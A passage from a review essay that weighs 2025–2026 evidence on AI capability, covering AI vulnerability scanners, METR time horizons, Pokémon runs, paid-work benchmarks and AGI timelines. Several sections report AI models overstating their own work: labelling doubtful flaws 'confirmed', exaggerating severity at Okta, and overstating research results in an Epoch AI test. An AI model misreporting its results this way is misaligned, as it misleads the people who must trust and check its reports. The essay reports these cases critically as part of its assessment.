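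curl's results were much less dramatic. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, received a scan on 6 May that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, his team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also turned up about 20 bugs that it did not present as vulnerabilities, with barely any false positives among them. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing".

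Stenberg had good reason to be unimpressed, but curl was by then a poor test of the differences between models. AI scanners from ZeroPath, Aisle and OpenAI had already led to 200 to 300 fixes and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. If earlier tools have removed 95 of a program's 100 flaws, even a perfect new tool can find only five. He acknowledged that later tools face harder bugs and Mythos might do much better on other projects.

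Forescout, a security company, ran the same two basic tests in 2025 and 2026. Between February and April 2025, around the time of Valentine's essay, it tried over 50 models, and 55% failed at basic vulnerability research. In 2026, all eight models it tried completed both tasks. The best models improved less than this suggests, because the first round included many weak models, while the second consisted of successors to the best performers and others with good scores elsewhere. In the first round, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already solved one task and partly solved the other. The 2026 models could also use a terminal and analysis tools, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of the tools.

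One of the newest finds is much more serious than anything in the curl lists. On 19 August 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of websites. They used their Wiz Atlas system with the models Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a timeline Willison quotes. The next day, they confirmed that an attacker could use the flaw to take control of a site without logging in. In October, Schneier (2026) passed on the advice to update PHP immediately.

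### False alarms and the people who check them

A scanner can find important flaws and still waste most of its users' time, as Forescout's hardest test shows. Forescout gave the eight models the code of OpenNDS, which runs login pages for Wi-Fi networks, and told them to report only critical flaws that would let an attacker run commands. Each model had five attempts. Only five of the 40 runs succeeded, three of them by Opus 4.6, while 28 reported something that was not real or did not qualify. One of Opus's successes was a flaw that Forescout's own researchers had missed.

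ZeroPath got similarly mixed results when it tested Opus 4.6 without its own product. *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection* (Walker, 2026) used 435 pairs of functions, which are short sections of a program. Each pair had one version with a known flaw and one with the flaw fixed. The best of four set-ups found the known flaw in 28.5% of pairs, which is impressive because human reviewers had once missed all of these flaws. But it also reported flaws in 43.2% of the fixed versions. Some of these may have been real flaws that nobody had noticed, though surely not most.

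Repeating the test changed which flaws the model found. With that set-up, Opus found 19.1% of the known flaws in all three runs and 36.8% in at least one. A customer who scans once would therefore miss flaws that a second scan might catch, and each extra scan produces more reports to check.

Later models have not solved the problem. Vercel's July 2026 benchmark, *DeepsecBench*, combines the share of flaws found and the share of reports that are correct into one score. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score, 35.58, presumably out of 100.

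*Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (Guillardoy and Nickels, 2026) describes this checking at Okta, a company that makes login software. Okta ran Mythos Preview and a security version of GPT-5.5 over hundreds of code repositories. The models regularly exaggerated how serious flaws were, for example by assuming that code was open to the internet when it was not. Engineers spent many weeks checking, reproducing and reporting the results. Okta had expected some of this extra work because it chose to run four different scanning procedures, which produced many duplicates.

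Guillardoy and Nickels got their best results when an expert directed the model towards risky parts of the code, but they don't say how many flaws or false positives there were. Such omissions make it hard to compare companies' accounts. Anthropic, ZeroPath and XBOW all benefit from publicising their successes, and no one is required to publish scans that find nothing.

More accurate reports don't necessarily mean less work for maintainers either. Stenberg describes a flood of good security reports as "high quality chaos". Anderegg (2026) worries about the many tiny projects that lack Mozilla's resources, and Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* identifies patching as a bigger bottleneck than discovery. According to Forescout, HackerOne, where XBOW had topped the ranking, paused bug bounties because AI-assisted research had grown. Faster work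 at one stage left people with more to do at the next, as it did for the programmers Demirer and colleagues studied.

### How much came from the models

A scanner's usability depends largely on how its findings are filtered after the first search. When Forescout scanned a newer version of OpenNDS with RAPTOR, a scaffold for security research, conventional analysers gave it 72 alerts. An AI review rejected 66. Forescout then gave a second agent a running copy of OpenNDS and had it try to trigger the remaining six, which eliminated four more. The last two were both real, previously unknown flaws, so filtering had raised the share of correct alerts from about 3% to 100%.

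But RAPTOR missed the flaw that Opus 4.6 had found from a simple prompt, because the scaffold's conventional analysers could not follow data from one programming language into another. Scaffolding like this removes bad reports, but it can also stop a good model from examining the vulnerable code.

The Firefox team relied on what it calls task verifiers, tools that let the model check whether it has achieved its goal. A crash is good evidence because a model can't produce one just by writing a confident explanation. The LessWrong practitioner who checked whether execution reached the reported line used a weaker version of the same principle.

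Walker's experiment gives the best numbers for separating the effect of the model from the effect of the engineering. It tests the model on pairs of vulnerable and fixed code, and counts a pair as correct only if the model reports a flaw in the vulnerable version and none in the fixed one. Random guessing would score about 25%, and GPT-4 scored 12.94% in a 2024 study. Opus 4.6 scored 13.6% when simply asked to list flaws, 19.3% when it had to give some evidence for each flaw, 20.1% when it had to give much more evidence, and 23.2% when it also had to consult a second agent.

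Scores rose by less than one point with two years of better models and by almost ten with better instructions, but the comparison is unfair to Opus. GPT-4 only had to answer yes or no, while Opus had to list specific flaws, and it lost the point if it noticed a second, real flaw in the fixed version. The test also showed models one function at a time, so they couldn't explore a codebase. Adding the second agent as a filter raised the share of fixed functions with reported flaws from 37.7% to 43.2%, perhaps because it had no running program to test the flaws on.

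The newer models seem to have improved most at exploring a codebase. Choosing where to look in a million lines of code is a part of the job that Valentine considered hard. Aisle argued that cheaper models could identify the same flaws as Mythos, but *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Aisle had supplied the relevant code and detailed hints. In another test the essay describes, researchers gave cheaper models tools and the right files but no hints about two of the flaws, and none of the models found either one.

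Engineering can make up for some of the difference between models. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model matched the leaders but needed more scaffolding. Better models need less of it. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic said on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that finding such bugs used to take fancy scaffolding, whereas now people can point an ordinary coding agent at a program and ask for a crash. PentesterLab (2026) reported that by August 2026 the security company Winfunc was removing detailed search instructions from its system but keeping the parts that remove duplicates and validate findings. The models had taken over much of the searching, but their results still needed external checks.

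### Whether models still prefer to look clever

Valentine's third explanation was that models prioritize sounding smart over following instructions, and some of the 2026 results fit it. In one OpenNDS run, GPT-5.3-codex reported a flaw that could only disrupt the software, although the prompt had asked for flaws that let an attacker run commands. The models Valentine used had called their doubtful findings "potential", but the Mythos scan of curl labelled five flaws "confirmed", of which the maintainers accepted only one.

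Okta's experience looks similar but is weaker evidence. Its agents first scanned the code without extra context, so they may not have known which programs were open to the internet. Valentine's prompts had included that kind of information.

Walker's results are a better test of the habit. When the prompt required Opus to give some evidence for each flaw, the share of fixed functions in which it reported a flaw fell from 52.4% to 36.6%, while the share of known flaws it found fell only from 27.1% to 25.1%. Much as Valentine suspected, the model had been reporting many things it would not report once it had to justify them, but changing the prompt removed a good part of the problem.

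Some models also didn't exaggerate their findings when they easily could have. In the other four OpenNDS runs, GPT-5.3-codex concluded that it had found nothing serious enough to report, and so missed a real flaw. The Mythos scan of curl stated at the start that new flaws were unlikely in the most heavily tested parts, and it reported none there.

The models' habit of exaggerating was therefore real, but it is a poor explanation for the stall Valentine described. Models went on to find serious flaws in Firefox and PHP while models at Okta still exaggerated, and engineers could filter out many of the exaggerations by requiring proof of each flaw. Requiring proof works best for flaws that crash a program. It helps much less in deciding whether documented behaviour should count as a vulnerability, as curl's maintainers had to do.

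## Long tasks, paid work and timelines

Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some level, such as doing most human intellectual work. Valentine said he would base his own almost exclusively on tests like Claude's attempts to play Pokémon, his experience in the code editor Cursor, and how well models handled long tasks like the ones people give employees.

Personal experience is weaker evidence than Pokémon or long tasks, which at least leave a record that other people can check. Valentine's impression reversed within months, and METR's first trial found that developers working in Cursor were wrong about whether AI had saved them time. People can also mistake a pleasant style for intelligence. One LessWrong user was impressed by the dense summaries from Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports, but later decided that most of them were "AI slop".

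### How Claude finished Pokémon

In Pokémon Red, a children's game from the 1990s, the player explores towns and caves, wins battles and solves puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got much further than earlier versions, but *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* put its play below even a child's level. Its main weakness was managing goals, priorities and attention over a long game.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the sister game, Pokémon Blue, in May 2025. Claude took another year, according to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), a LessWrong post by people who had followed the runs. Gemini's early win relied heavily on its scaffold, which gave it a map, information about which squares it could walk on, and separate agents for finding paths and solving boulder puzzles. Gemini later won with much less help, including once with a scaffold comparable to Claude's.

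Claude Opus 4.5 spent over 50,000 reasoning steps in one office building because it kept ignoring a key card on the floor. Opus 4.6 was much faster but then spent months in a cave near the end of the game, where the player has to push boulders onto switches. The post attributes this to poor vision. A viewer pointed out that Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed the odd-looking tile but dismissed it as decoration, which would be a failure of reasoning.

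Opus 4.7 recognised the switches and finished the game in May 2026. The developer had updated the scaffold so that the model could zoom in, store screenshots and press more buttons per turn, but Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming. Earlier changes had also removed some help, including a second copy of Claude that criticised the first one's play. Nobody has run the older models in the new scaffold, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

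The post describes Opus 4.7 as only somewhat smarter than its predecessors, with small gains that finally added up to a win. When people judge a test mainly by whether the model finishes, steady progress can therefore go unnoticed for a year and then look sudden. Pokémon results are also contaminated, because the models were trained on walkthroughs and recall where some items and exits are.

Anthropic later announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten another game in the series, Pokémon FireRed, from screenshots alone. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, by qingze, confirmed that the result was real. But the model's reasoning included information that was not on the screen, so the win did not come from vision alone.

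### How METR measures task length

Five days before Valentine published his essay, METR introduced a broader measure of how well models handle long tasks, the 50% time horizon. This is the time skilled people take to complete tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating task length to the model's probability of success. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

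The curve gives a model with horizon *h* a probability of 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*) of completing a task of length *t*, where *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *h* was about one hour and *b* was close to 1, so the formula is roughly *h*/(*h* + *t*). The model would complete about 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

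This may explain part of what ZeroPath saw. A reader in the LessWrong discussion doubted that a professional could do ZeroPath's kind of work in anything close to an hour. If that is right, it was already reasonable to expect from METR's results that models would struggle. Suppose a job takes a person 16 hours. By the simplified formula, a model with a half-hour horizon would succeed 3% of the time, and one with a one-hour horizon 6% of the time. A customer would hardly notice that doubling. A model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 43% of the time. Steady progress could therefore look like a stall in early 2025 and a transformation a year later. This only partly explains ZeroPath's experience, because its scanner splits the job into shorter steps and Valentine saw little improvement on those either.

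METR originally estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Going from a one-hour horizon in March 2025 to a 16-hour horizon takes four doublings. That would take 28 months (until July 2027) at seven months per doubling, or 16 months (until July 2026) at four.

The faster schedule has fitted better so far. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data, lists a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is one doubling every three to four months. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, but even 5.3 hours would mean a doubling about every five months. (METR enlarged its set of tasks in between, so the comparison is rough.)

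In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The tasks had begun to saturate, as ZeroPath's internal benchmark had. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model had misread subtle instructions and chosen poor measures of success.

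### Where the horizons mislead

Valentine objected that METR's tasks need little memory, which favours models. In one hour-long example, the task is to write a decoder for some files, and a model might fit all the files into its context and write the program from scratch. An engineer might also need an hour to fix a bug in a large project, but would draw on months of knowledge about how the project works, far more than a model can take in at once.

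One reader replied that the bias could be in the opposite direction, since a person's working memory is much smaller than a model's context. Another argued that models could not keep improving at long tasks unless they were also getting better at using long contexts. But in some long tasks, each step needs only the previous step's result, and a model can improve at those just by making fewer mistakes. METR accepts much of Valentine's point. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, not to what someone who already knows the project could do.

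Epoch AI's *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025) discusses why AI had not automated more work if it could do hour-long tasks. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) One reason is that horizons depend heavily on the type of work. In 2025, the best models succeeded only a little over 40% of the time on a test of simple computer use, with tasks that took people about two minutes. A similar analysis of chess would have given chess computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, although they could do almost nothing else.

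Epoch AI also points to reliability. By the simplified formula, a model with a one-hour horizon could do only tasks of about 36 seconds with 99% success. METR warns that nobody can measure 99% horizons properly yet. Doing so would take around 300 very different tasks of each length, and if even a few per cent were faulty, every model's measured 99% horizon could be zero.

Finally, real tasks are hard to separate from their context. Answering an email about a job takes a few minutes, and a model can write a good reply, but it needs information about whether the recipient wants the job, when they are free and what they discussed with the sender last week. An employee picks up such facts without anyone writing them down.

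Reliability has improved more slowly than the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon rose from about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, nearly a fivefold increase, while the 50% horizon grew twelvefold. Some of this difference may come from the method. In a January 2026 list of limitations, one of the original METR paper's main authors explains that the fitted curve has too few parameters to fit easy and hard tasks separately. Improvement on the hardest tasks can therefore flatten the curve and lower a model's 80% horizon.

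The same list says that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. It also concedes that companies can train models on anything a computer can grade, so automatically scored benchmarks will tend to overestimate real performance. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong essay, argues that the chart measures the skills that AI companies train for, and that with only 14 tasks in the most relevant range of lengths, one or two extra successes could raise a horizon significantly.

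According to Understanding AI, when an earlier estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. METR may have hired stronger professionals for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

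Even a reliable doubling time may not describe steady growth in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is a reason to discount some of the growth before 2025, but not the growth since Valentine's essay, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon longer than 30 minutes.

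### Whether anyone would pay for the work

OpenAI found that the price of a freelance software task did not predict whether a model would succeed at it, which is odd if price roughly reflects the hours an engineer needs. In METR's January list, the author mentions this result and says they still cannot explain it. Task length alone is therefore a poor guide to which paid tasks models can do.

People's experiences with AI at work already varied when Valentine wrote. A reader at a market research and consulting firm said that six months earlier, staff had needed training to get value from AI, but that it could now automate about half of the firm's work for $50 per person per month. The reader thought a few small improvements could raise that share to 80% within months. The firm's work was largely research and writing, which may suit a chatbot better than searching a large codebase for flaws.

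Valentine complained that Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard academic questions, does not test whether a model can finish jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, comes close to the test he wanted. It measures how often AI agents' work on real paid freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's.

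At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is strong evidence against the idea that models improve only on exams. But Fable 5.2 fell short on nearly three projects in five, and a customer who can't tell good work from bad would have to pay someone to check every project.

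Valentine also offered to bet that the first model to saturate Humanity's Last Exam would still be unemployable as a software engineer. He did not say what score would count as saturation or what a model would have to do to be employable, so the prediction is hard to settle. The Remote Labor Index suggests that models have become employable if that means being able to do some paid projects, but the best evidence suggests they have not if it means being able to replace a member of staff.

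In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the organisation's general index of AI capabilities. Research at Epoch AI differs from software engineering, but the result supports the idea behind Valentine's bet, that a model can lead the benchmarks and still not be good enough to hire.

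### What the gap means for timelines

In the debate around Valentine's essay, Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on LessWrong, argued that models were improving mostly on tests with clear questions and answers. His view implies later timelines, because a model could master every such test and still be unable to run a project. But Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, thought that agents were improving fast at longer tasks.

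Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, checked the trend in August 2025. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. He had thought much faster progress was possible, perhaps an 8-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but had not involved any very large jumps.

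Kokotajlo expected the doublings to speed up. He found it implausible that an AI able to do any ten-year project would need years of further progress before it could do a 160-year one, since it would already have the skills that long projects demand. He suggested that each doubling might take 10% less time than the last. If the first takes four months, all the doublings together take 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. Counting from March 2025, the horizon would become infinite in July 2028. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland forecast AGI for 2028.

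The date depends heavily on that 10%. The horizon becomes infinite in November 2031 if each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, in November 2026 if it takes 20% less, and never if the time stays the same. Other readers objected that skills may improve gradually without reaching a point where length stops mattering. Kokotajlo agreed that this was logically possible if a horizon measures only what an AI can do, not whether it does as well as people. According to METR's January list, changing the same kind of assumption in the AI Futures Project's later model can move the predicted arrival of the first AI able to take over a company's coding from 2028 to 2050.

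*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, overestimated progress on some of its early measures. Commenters in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that its curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. GPT-5.2, released that December, reached about 66 minutes, with an upper estimate of 132. The scenario also forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025, when the best actual score was about 75%.

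Forecasters have also been too cautious. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee wrote that the software engineering predictions they had made in mid-January for all of 2026 already felt much too conservative a month later.

A gap between benchmarks and real work does not necessarily change timelines much. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those based on Google's. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, real work would lag behind the benchmark by about 20 months if horizons doubled every four months, or about 35 months if they doubled every seven.

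But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts predicted. If this continues, the lag will keep growing and METR's trend will be a poor guide to when AI can do a job. Naam compared the companies' data with horizons extrapolated from general capability scores rather than horizons METR had measured, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation.

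The best evidence for short timelines concerns AI research itself. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also reports METR's finding that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

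Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thought the findings clearly shortened the expected time until AI automates AI research. He was less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because researchers might run short of computing power for experiments. Part of the evidence for the speed-up is a rise in Epoch AI's capabilities index. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on that index but did not meet Epoch AI's standard for employees.

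Speeding up researchers is also easier than replacing them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method and still did not fully solve the task.

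METR found a similar weakness in November 2026, when it expanded its tests of public models to include longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

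In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. A computer can check whether code passes a test or a proof is valid, so companies can train models on millions of attempts. But it may take years to find out whether a research direction was the right choice. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. On that view, even an accurate forecast of METR's time horizons would not be enough to predict when AI will take over most intellectual work.
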